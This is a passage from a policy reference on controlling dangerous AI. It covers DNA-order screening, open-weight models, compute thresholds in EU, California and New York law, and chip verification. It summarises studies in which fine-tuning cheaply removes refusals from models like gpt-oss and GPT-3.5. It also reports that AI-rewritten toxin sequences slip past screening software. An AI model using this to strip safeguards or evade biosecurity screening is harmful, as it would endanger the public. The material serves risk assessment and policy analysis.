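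The claim about politics also goes further than the evidence. None of the six features measures politics, so the conclusion rests on interpreting the exceptions. The Iran deal fits the claim badly, because seven governments and the European Union took part and only Iran was inspected. The four highest-scoring agreements all deal with large objects or measurable materials. A missile takes a factory to build and a vehicle to move, and inspectors can weigh uranium. Bacteria can regrow from a vial, so even governments with as little trust in each other as Washington and Moscow, and as much power to insist on inspections, would have found less to count. Politics and the nature of the weapon probably both matter, and a comparison of 31 agreements cannot separate their effects. High scores did not make agreements last, either, since none of the top four still operates.

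### Screening DNA orders

Where inspectors cannot monitor production plants, governments can try to control what goes into them. Iraq's weapons program bought its first microbes from foreign culture collections, which now check their customers much more carefully. Synthetic DNA offers a way around these checks. Companies make DNA to order from a sequence the customer sends, mostly for ordinary research. In 2002 American scientists used such DNA to make infectious poliovirus without a natural sample.

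Many gene synthesis companies screen their orders. They compare each requested sequence with databases of dangerous microbes and toxins, and check that the customer is a real institution with a plausible reason for the order. If an order matches and the explanation is poor, the company can refuse it and tell the authorities. Several large producers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to apply common standards, and its members have estimated that they account for about 80% of the market.

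Screening orders for DNA and microbes can give warning earlier than any inspection and may stop a project before production begins. It works best against individuals and small groups, who have to buy these materials. A government can make its own DNA, take microbes from nature or its own hospitals, and keep a culture indefinitely. Screening would have done nothing to stop the Soviet programme. It also covers only the starting material, whereas inspectors in Iraq learned something about the scale of production from controls on growth medium and fermenters.

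Screening of synthetic DNA orders has been voluntary for most of its history, and nothing in the Biological Weapons Convention specifically requires it. In 2024 the United States tried to require scientists with federal grants to buy only from companies that screened. A presidential order in May 2025 told officials to revise or replace those rules within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a replacement. The order also called for a plan to cover buyers without federal funding, whom the 2024 rules had left out. Britain's 2024 guidance was also voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a law that would require companies to screen if the European Parliament and member governments approve it.

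Voluntary rules put companies that screen DNA orders at a disadvantage, because screening costs money and refused customers can go elsewhere. In a test made public in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology obtained pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 36 of the 38 companies they tried. Each company also sees only its own orders. Laboratories can buy benchtop machines that make DNA on the spot, so a rule that covers only mail-order suppliers will miss some production.

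AI has also made screening harder, because screening depends on recognising sequences that resemble known threats. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that AI design tools could rewrite the sequences of known toxins so that screening software often missed them. They warned the software's makers before publishing, and the updated versions caught about 97% of the rewritten sequences that seemed most likely to work. The study was done entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of the redesigned toxins would have been harmful.

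## Open-weight AI models and cheap fine-tuning

If a government listed dangerous AI models and banned their publication, much as companies screen DNA orders against a list of dangerous sequences, the list would miss most of the danger. Suppose a developer tests a new general-purpose model, finds that it refuses requests for help with weapons, and publishes the weights. The model would not belong on the list, but a stranger could download it and fine-tune it in an afternoon to answer those requests. No regulator would have tested the modified copy or known that it existed.

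Adding modified copies to the list later would not work either. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that by 2025 Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosted more than two million, and that users were increasingly uploading modified versions of other people's models. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers unlisted poisons by banning any chemical that its holder means to use as a weapon. A similar rule for AI could make the stranger's copy illegal, but it would not help anyone find it.

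### Stored work

A published general-purpose model resembles Iran's 60% uranium in that most of the work is already done, and anyone who downloads the model has only a small last step left. This comparison, which is this reference's own, suggests that a limit on fine-tuning would be as hard to enforce as a limit on enriching uranium from 60% to 90%.

Published weights are in some ways harder to control than Iran's uranium. Each bomb would have used up part of the uranium, but fine-tuning a copy of a model leaves the original unchanged, so one download can supply any number of dangerous versions. Iran could also give up its uranium by shipping it abroad or diluting it while inspectors watched. A developer cannot take back published weights, so controls on them have to act before publication.

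In another way, the comparison is too pessimistic. Enriching 60% uranium to 90% takes a known amount of work, but a model may lack the knowledge a particular weapon requires. Several teams have tried to measure how much work remains, which depends on what the developer put into the model.

### Developers attack their own models

Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) assumes an attacker with expert staff, good training software and more than a million dollars for computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to stop refusing harmful requests, then trained separate versions to do as well as possible at biology and at breaking into computer systems.

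Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. In biology, the fine-tuned version scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on every internal test but one, where it was one point ahead. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than a leading open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Fine-tuning helped much less with hacking, and the model did not complete an attack on any of five simulated networks without hints. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management, which extra training on hacking did not fix.

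OpenAI classes a model's biological ability as "High" if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The company had already placed o3 below that threshold. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group also placed the fine-tuned gpt-oss below it, and that on most biology tests some other open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

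Thinking Machines, an American AI company, made similar checks on its open models Inkling and Inkling-Small. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes internal tests, trials by four outside organisations, and versions it had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. Those versions gave no new help with weapons or hacking, and the company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

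Both decisions were based partly on a comparison with what was already public, which makes each release easier to justify than the one before. If every developer may go slightly beyond the best open model, ten releases can reach a level that nobody would have approved in one step, much like the "creep-out" that Heinonen described for uranium stocks. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say developers should also judge a model's absolute risk.

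The results also go out of date quickly. On a general capabilities index compiled by Epoch AI, a research organisation, gpt-oss scores about 141 and o3 about 147. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot published with open weights in April 2026, scores about 152. Claude Opus 4 scores 143, and Anthropic added stricter protections to it in May 2025 because the company could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make weapons. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies took similar precautions that year. The index measures general ability, so Kimi K2.6's higher score does not prove that it would help someone make weapons more than Claude Opus 4 did. But nobody can monitor everyone who downloads Kimi K2.6 the way Anthropic can monitor its users.

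### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold what it has learned, so fine-tuning can reverse it cheaply. A developer could instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering its training text. Researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Oxford tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), varying how strictly they filtered it. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list linked to dangerous biology, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A gentler version used a second program to check some of the flagged documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used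 for training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The standard test had four choices per question, and always picking the longest answer got 46% of the questions right, so they dropped those that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also tested each answer without showing the model the alternatives. On that harder test, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

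The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subjects. The filtered models resisted this better than models with any of the other defences. Earlier defences, which developers add after the main training, fail within several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer, and some weaken when a user fine-tunes the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps. As a share of the original training:

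305 million ÷ 550 billion ≈ 0.055%

A token takes about as much computing to process in fine-tuning as in the original training, so this is also roughly the share of training compute. Five hundred steps of the same size, enough to undo the earlier defences, would process about 15 million tokens, or 0.003% of the original training. An attacker could instead train the filtered model on everything the strictest filter removed, which would probably restore most of the knowledge. If those documents were of average length, this would take about 47 billion tokens, or 8.5% of the original training. The table compares these shares with the uranium figures for Iran.

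| Starting point | Work still to do, as a share of the whole |
|---|---|
| Uranium at 3.67% | 24% |
| Uranium at 60% | 1.2% |
| Open model with safeguards added after the main training | 0.003% or less |
| Open model with filtered training data | More than 0.055%, perhaps up to 8.5% |

Separative work and tokens are different quantities, so the comparison is only rough, but it puts an ordinary open model several hundred times closer to the finished product than 60% uranium is. Filtering could move the model back to somewhere between 60% uranium and reactor fuel, or it could have much less effect.

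The range in the last row is wide because the researchers spent little on attacking their own models. Each attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 to rent. The attacker that Wallace and colleagues imagined could spend ten thousand times as much. Filtering therefore stops a casual attacker, but nobody has shown how well it would work against a well-funded one.

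Filtered models answered well when O'Brien and colleagues supplied the relevant scientific abstract with each question. Circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics, prevented this. But none of the defences, alone or together, withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. The researchers point out that an attacker who can already find the right text may gain little from the model.

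OpenAI roughly halved the amount of biology in several of the datasets it used to train gpt-oss, yet Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well at biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not cut in that way. This is compatible with the results of *Deep Ignorance*, because a model can learn a fact from the half that remains, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything on the subject. The largest open models raise a more serious doubt about filtering, because they have more than a hundred times as many parameters as those in *Deep Ignorance*. Thinking Machines, which favours more research on filtering, concedes that a capable model might work out the missing knowledge by reasoning.

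### Removing an ability after training

Developers have to filter data before training, but they often discover what a model can do only afterwards. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) of the AI company Reflection looked for a way to remove an ability from a finished model. A useful method would have to remove the chosen ability, withstand an attacker's attempts to restore it, and leave related abilities intact. None of the methods they tested in November 2026 did all three. They used public models with at most 8 billion parameters and, for safety, tested the methods on harmless stand-ins for dangerous abilities, including knowledge of capital cities, film directors and the programming language Perl.

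Facts were hard to remove completely. Two models that the researchers had trained to hide geography refused all 159 test questions, such as "What is the capital of Canada?" When the researchers gave them candidate answers that included the right one, the models picked it 91% of the time, close to the unaltered model's 96%. This is weaker evidence than the 91% suggests, because a much smaller model had suggested the candidates, and its own most frequent answer was right slightly more often over all 159 questions than the defended models' choice. Other edits gave clearer evidence that facts remained. They cut the models' scores on completing a sentence with the right fact to about half, yet the same models still identified every right answer when asked yes-or-no questions.

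Skills were hard to remove cleanly. In all five attempts, a gentle edit to one of a model's 36 layers removed much of its skill in Perl without serious damage to two related languages, Python and Bash, but training on eight examples then restored at least half of what it had lost. Edits to more layers did too much damage to be useful. In one run, the share of Perl problems the model solved dropped from 46% to 11% within six steps, which left the researchers little chance to stop at the right moment. Other runs damaged Bash before they had removed enough Perl.

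Proud and Fram trained three models to withstand a known technique for editing out refusals. The models still refused at least 89% of the time when the researchers used that technique, but the resistance did not extend to fine-tuning, which removed the refusals from all three in eight steps.

They also found that a developer can be misled by testing the copy used for training instead of the one it publishes. Developers usually train with high-precision numbers and publish a rounded version, and rounding can erase small changes to the weights. In two early experiments, the rounded copy lost between a half and a seventh as much ability as the training copy. Rounding also erased most of the ability that the gentlest attacks restored, but it hardly reduced what stronger attacks restored, so it does not protect a model.

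These models are small, and removing Perl is only a rough stand-in for removing knowledge of weapons. Proud and Fram nevertheless conclude that removal after training "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today." On this evidence, a developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a finished model can keep the weights private or train a new model on filtered data, but it has no reliable way to remove the ability from the existing model.

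### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag between the best closed model and the best open one gives governments and companies warning time. When a closed model shows a dangerous ability, they can expect a freely available model to have it after roughly that lag.

Epoch AI measures the gap between open-weight and closed models with its general index. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses a similar index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis and counts back to the day a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from Epoch, estimate the gap only for hacking.

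| Source | Date (2026) | What it covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI | July | Hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Barry | October | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | 3 December | General ability, best open model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 93 days |
| Raschka | 3 December | General ability, best American open model (Amazon Ergo) | 177 days |

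These figures depend on the date as well as the test. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and that lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months in hacking for most of 2025. The gap has since narrowed, though Barry's later estimate is at the long end of AISI's new range.

Public tests probably understate how far open models trail closed ones. The blog post *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and estimated a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions cannot leak into training data. Amazon (2026) published results with its open model Ergo that show the same pattern. On DeepSWE, a public programming test, the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 78, while the closed models Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored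 71. On Amazon's private programming tasks, Kimi scored 59, Claude 85 and GPT-6 Astra 81. Amazon might prefer tests on which Ergo beats other open models, but it has no obvious reason to favor closed rivals.

Distillation, training one model on another's outputs, helps keep the gap short because a follower can learn from worked answers instead of working them out itself. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect millions of its models' answers for this purpose. The accusation does not show how much those answers contributed to the companies' progress.

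Distillation also has limits. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss on a stronger internal model's successful solutions to hacking exercises, but gpt-oss's scores did not improve. They had a few hundred exercises at most, so training on millions of answers might work better. Distillation alone cannot easily make an open model better than the one it copies. A follower also can't start collecting answers until it has access to the closed model, so a developer can delay imitators by keeping a model private or offering it only to vetted customers. If distillation accounts for much of the open models' progress, decisions about how to release closed models partly determine when open models catch up.

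Whether a few months of warning is enough depends on what defenders do with it. AISI describes the gap as a preparation period for defenders who can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Defenders without access have the same few months but can't use those models to prepare. Raschka notes that laboratories may reach a given level in private before they release anything, which gives a longer warning to the laboratories and anyone they tell, but not to the public.

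### What a model does not supply

A model supplies information, advice and computer code. It could have replaced some of the experts at Al Hakam but not the fermenters or growth medium, so inspectors could still have found the purchases that helped expose Iraq's weapons program.

Laboratory skill is harder to judge. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat the expert benchmark on written questions about the stages of a biological attack, but it fell short of experts at working out why a laboratory procedure had gone wrong, even though Wallace and colleagues had given it extra training for that task. One of their tests used procedures that scientists with doctorates had carried out themselves and had not published online, so the model could not look up the answers. The tests were all written, and nobody tested whether a novice with the model's help could do the work at a bench. Models have improved a great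 deal since August 2025, and the shortfall in written troubleshooting may have shrunk.

Open-weight models make it easier to get the knowledge needed for biological weapons, but controls on materials and DNA orders still apply, and they become more important as a result. A small group without experts was once unlikely to get far enough to order anything. With a capable model it might, and the supplier's check could be the first sign that the group exists.

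Hacking has no such physical stage. The attacker needs a computer, a target and enough chips to run the model, which anyone can rent. AISI ran open models on a simulated attack against a company network, a task it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. One attempt cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against about $85 with the closed models used for comparison. GLM-5.2 stalled about a third of the way through the 32 steps, and the simulated network had no defenders watching it, so these attempts were far from a successful attack on a well-run company. But once an open model can complete such an attack, an attacker can get it in about the time it takes to download, so defenders have to fix their systems before the weights are released.

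### Whether to publish the weights

The main argument for restricting release is that release cannot be undone. According to AISI, a developer that publishes a model can no longer watch for misuse, ban users, improve the model's safeguards or withdraw it. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, add that laboratories' release decisions can directly affect the risks from weapons of mass destruction, and that laboratories act faster than governments can write rules. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, would let developers open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can manage its risks. They observe that one company can now freely publish a kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release.

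Thinking Machines proposes to widen access in stages. Defenders would get a model early to find and repair weaknesses, the public would then use it under monitoring, and the weights might be released later if the evidence allowed. In a middle stage, hosted fine-tuning, customers would train the model on their own data while the company kept the weights and could cut off anyone who misused it. The company sells such a service, so it has a commercial interest in this stage, and it admits that it has not yet worked out what evidence should justify each move to the next stage. Staging also gives defenders extra time only until someone else publishes an equal model. A developer at the closed frontier can therefore give them a few months, while a developer whose model only matches existing open ones can give them none.

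Filtering training data costs little and needs no agreement between competitors, so it is the easiest of these measures to adopt. It suits biology better than hacking, because much dangerous biology consists of specific findings in specific documents, while hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. Proud and Fram damaged Bash when they removed Perl, which suggests that hacking would be hard to separate from programming.

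In a 2024 experiment, ten training examples costing less than $0.20 undid the safeguards of OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the same attack worked on Meta's open Llama 2. Gomes cites this to argue that restricting open weights misses the problem, because closed models have the same weakness wherever their owners let customers fine-tune them. Gomes is right that the two models shared a weakness, but OpenAI could change its fine-tuning service or close the customer's account as soon as it learned of the attack, whereas Meta could do nothing about the copies of Llama 2 that people had already downloaded.

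Gomes's argument about displacement is stronger. Most countries cannot train advanced models, and only 39 host large public cloud centres. If governments restricted open weights without offering an alternative, users in countries that cannot train their own models could become more dependent on a few foreign companies or turn to suppliers that nobody oversees. Some of the evidence for this is indirect, such as a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that their employees were using forbidden AI tools. Those employees were mostly ordinary workers ignoring office rules, so the survey is weak evidence of how people seeking weapons would behave. Gomes would keep weights open and move the controls to the chips that run them.

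Openness also helps defenders. Thinking Machines points out that researchers learned how shallow refusal training is by studying open weights, and that the winners of a US government contest to find and fix software flaws had fine-tuned a model to do it. Vetted access to closed models could provide some of these benefits, but the models' owner would choose who got access and could revoke it.

A country that restricted open weights on its own would gain little at present. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against one. By Raschka's figures, the best Chinese open model is about three months ahead of the best American one, so an American ban would have kept Amazon Ergo off the internet but left the more capable Kimi K3.1 Pro available to everyone, including attackers. American researchers and defenders who need access to model weights would then have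 had to rely mainly on Chinese models.

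## Legal thresholds based on training compute

Nobody can recall published weights, so a law that applies only after a dangerous model appears will usually take effect too late. The European Union, California and New York have instead written rules that apply at the production stage, once a company uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations to train a model. These thresholds measure the computation used in training, not what the model can do.

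### Why lawmakers chose compute

A company has to reserve chips before it trains a large model, so it knows roughly how much compute the model will take well before it knows what the model will be able to do. Compute is also easy to calculate. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let a company multiply the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. For some large language models, a company can instead use an approximation:

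training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

The Commission favors training compute because it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number, but concedes that it is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

Very large training runs are also hard to hide, though less so at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP than at the American one of 10^26. In the Commission's example, an H100 chip averages about 500 trillion operations a second. At that speed, 5,000 chips would reach 10^25 in 47 days. They would need about 6 megawatts, and hundreds of data centres use more. Reaching 10^26 in the same time would take 50,000 chips and about 60 megawatts, which is much more conspicuous. Neither threshold depends on finding secret data centres, because all three laws rely on companies to report themselves.

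The United States was the first to use a compute threshold. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, presumably because a specialised model can be dangerous at a much smaller size. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

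### The European rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on a model's "provider", usually the company that develops it and puts it on the European market. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can produce language, or images or video from text. The provider of such a model must document it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data.

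The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then also test the model, reduce any risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Providers of smaller models are excused from some of the paperwork if they publish the weights under a free licence, but providers of models with systemic risk are not.

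A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate their training compute before the main training run starts. In the 47-day example, a notice sent two weeks into the run would still leave about a month of training. That month is warning time in the arms control sense, but the provider does not need permission to continue.

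Companies' estimates of training compute may be wrong by up to 30%, so a company near the threshold could honestly report 9 × 10^24 floating-point operations for a run that used 1.1 × 10^25.

A provider can rebut the presumption by proving that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot argue that its safeguards make the model harmless. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 operations if the model's abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists.

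This standard rises as the technology improves, because the Commission compares each model with the most advanced ones of the day. A model that would have worried regulators in 2025 could later escape the stricter duties because better models exist, even though it would be no less useful to someone making a weapon.

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now inspect models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, amended the Act to simplify how governments and companies carry it out. Some other parts of the Act will not apply until 2028,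 according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated this October.

### When a modifier becomes responsible

Any further training by the original provider counts towards the same model's total, even after release. Someone else who modifies the model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects its abilities, generality or systemic risk. The Commission's rule of thumb is that this happens when the modification takes more than a third as much compute as the original training. If the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other.

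Suppose someone fine-tunes a 70-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens, about the amount of text that O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^8) ≈ 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP

Eight H100s could do this in about nine hours, for roughly $200 in rent. A third of 10^25 is 3.3 × 10^24, about 26,000 times as much compute. Even the lower threshold, a third of 10^23, is about 260 times as much.

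Model size cancels out of the comparison, so the one-third rule depends only on the number of tokens. A model of this size would reach 10^25 FLOP after training on about 24 trillion tokens, and a modifier would then have to use about 8 trillion more to become its provider. The table compares that threshold with several modifications that take less compute.

| Modification of a 70-billion-parameter model trained with 10^25 FLOP | Tokens | FLOP | How far below the line |
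|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples of 500 tokens, each used five times | 25,000 | 1 × 10^16 | 300 million times |
| The fine-tuning above | 300 million | 1.3 × 10^20 | 26,000 times |
| A million dollars of rented chips, at about $3 an hour each | 1.4 trillion | 6 × 10^23 | 6 times |
| Restoring everything that a strict data filter removed, at 8.5% of the original training | 2 trillion | 8.5 × 10^23 | 4 times |
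| One third of the original training | 7.9 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | On the line |

Every attack on model safeguards in the previous section uses less compute than the threshold, including the one by the hypothetical attacker with a million dollars. The rule applies to a company that retrains an open model on an industrial scale. The Commission thinks that few modifications currently qualify and describes the rule as forward-looking. Gomes calls the result a "regulatory blind spot" because the most dangerous modifications need very little compute.

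The threshold is only a guideline, and the Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act. The Commission could argue that removing a model's refusals significantly changes its systemic risk, however little compute it takes. That argument might help against a company that sells the modified model, but not against a person who modifies a model and keeps it, because the Act's duties apply to those who put models on the market.

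### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other substantial modifications. But a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, that much compute on the model. Someone who fine-tunes another company's frontier model with less compute than that therefore produces a frontier model without becoming a frontier developer. The fine-tuning in the example would use about 1/800,000 of the compute required.

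On a plain reading of the definitions, a frontier model could have no frontier developer. If one company trains and publishes a model using 9 × 10^25 operations, and another trains it further with 2 × 10^25, the total passes 10^26, but neither company has used that much. In Europe, the first company would have been responsible from 10^25 onwards, but the second would not have become a provider, because it used only 22% of the original compute.

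Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary. The original applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute. It also covered models distilled from them, with a threshold of $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amendment dropped the distillation clause and adopted California's definitions, as the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) shows.

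| | European Union | California | New York, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Does the developer's own fine-tuning count? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| When does someone who modifies another's model become responsible? | After using about a third of the original compute | After personally using more than 10^26 | After personally using more than 10^26 |
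| Can regulators add a model below the threshold? | Yes, because of its abilities or impact | No | No |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Status in December 2026 | In force, with fines since August | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

California and New York reserve their main duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York originally defined large developers by what they spent on compute. The revenue test spares small companies but does not measure how dangerous a model is. A smaller company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must still publish basic facts about it and report serious incidents, but the main penalties in both laws apply only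 to large developers.

California's legislature evidently knew that its threshold was incomplete, because it acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further laws. From 2027, a state department must review the law's definitions every year and consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders could check this.

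### A filter that triggers testing

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the threshold is only a first filter. It singles out a handful of companies, which the law then requires to test their models. California's large developers, for example, must set their own capability thresholds, check their models against them and publish how they do it. The Chemical Weapons Convention's 200-tonne threshold for unlisted chemicals works similarly, making a plant subject to possible inspection without implying that anyone there is making weapons.

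Testing could also help with cheap modifications. The Commission justifies its one-third threshold partly by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee the effects of larger changes. This implies that smaller changes are foreseeable and belong in the original provider's risk assessment. Before publishing a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a company would then have to consider what a stranger could do to it for $200, as OpenAI and Thinking Machines did with theirs. This seems the best answer to Gomes, because it moves the duty from thousands of unknown modifiers to one known company that can still decide not to publish.

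However, it works only for models that the filter catches. OpenAI reported that training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million H100-hours. By the Commission's method, that is about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and it would be no more than 7.5 × 10^24 even if every chip ran at full speed. Unless OpenAI used much more compute to generate training data, which the Commission would count, the model was below the European threshold. It nevertheless scored only slightly below o3 on Epoch AI's index, and OpenAI's attempt to make it as dangerous as possible was voluntary. Missing a dangerous model is a worse error than requiring some unnecessary testing of a harmless one, because nobody may notice the danger until the weights are public.

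### Cheaper training and longer thinking

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that pace has continued, matching a model that took 10^25 FLOP when the European duties began in August 2025 would take a quarter as much compute in December 2026. More capable models therefore fall below a fixed threshold each year. The Commission can change the threshold, but lowering it to keep up would also cover many more models, most of them harmless.

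Distillation widens the gap because the Commission counts the compute used to generate the original model's answers, unless those answers are public, but not the compute used to train that model. A developer can therefore benefit from a 10^26 training run while reporting a small fraction of that compute. The clause New York dropped would have covered some distilled models.

A model can also gain ability after training when users run it with more computation, which training thresholds do not count. Developers now train models to work through a problem in many steps, and the same model does better when it is given more steps. Users can also run a model many times and keep the best result. If it succeeds at a task in one attempt out of ten, and the attempts are independent, twenty attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts help most with tasks such as hacking, where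 the user can quickly see which attempt worked, and less with laboratory work, where each failure may take weeks.

### Measuring ability instead

Testing a model's abilities directly avoids all of these problems. A test works regardless of how efficiently the developer trained the model or whether the model copied another. Testers can also let the model compute for as long as a determined user would. The AI Act lets the Commission add benchmarks to its criteria.

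Testing can't give notice before training starts because it requires a model, although testers can examine versions saved during the run. Results also depend on the testers' effort. Wallace and colleagues had to fine-tune gpt-oss to find out what it could do without its refusals, and a company with a release date has little reason to be that thorough. Public tests also become less useful as their questions leak into training data.

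On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a measure that falls between training compute and capability tests. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The measure, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

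To calculate it, testers show a model some text and record the probability it gave to each word that actually came next:

perplexity = (p1 × p2 × … × pN)^(−1/N)

If a model gives four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity falls when a company trains more efficiently as well as when it uses more compute, so a perplexity threshold would catch some of the progress that a FLOP threshold misses. Testers could also measure perplexity during training, on text that the developer had never seen.

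Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which Jared Kaplan published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. However, he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. Kaplan also led the 2020 scaling study that the Commission cites for its compute formula.

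Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, not for predicting text, so it can make a model much better at programming or hacking without lowering its perplexity. A company near a perplexity limit would therefore have a reason to spend its compute on reinforcement learning. It could also deliberately make a model slightly worse at predicting text without losing much that its customers care about. These objections are serious if perplexity is the only limit, but less so if laboratories use it alongside direct tests and compute totals, which include reinforcement learning.

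None of these measures would identify a dangerous copy of a model if they were taken only on the original. Removing a model's refusals takes almost no compute and need not change how well it predicts ordinary text. A regulator would have to test the copy itself to detect the change, and would first have to know that the copy existed.

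## Proposals to verify who holds AI chips and what they run

European and American laws rely on companies to report their own AI training. Two rival governments that agreed to limit AI would want better evidence than each other's reports, and several groups have designed ways to get it. No such agreement exists, and engineers have not yet built much of the equipment these designs require.

### Why the designs start with chips

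Anyone can copy data and algorithms, and researchers carry much of what they know in their heads. Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024) argued that computing power is a better point of control, because outsiders can detect and count it, suppliers can refuse to sell it, and few companies make the chips that provide it. A handful of factories in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and China produce advanced AI chips, and the most advanced factories need machines that only one Dutch company makes.

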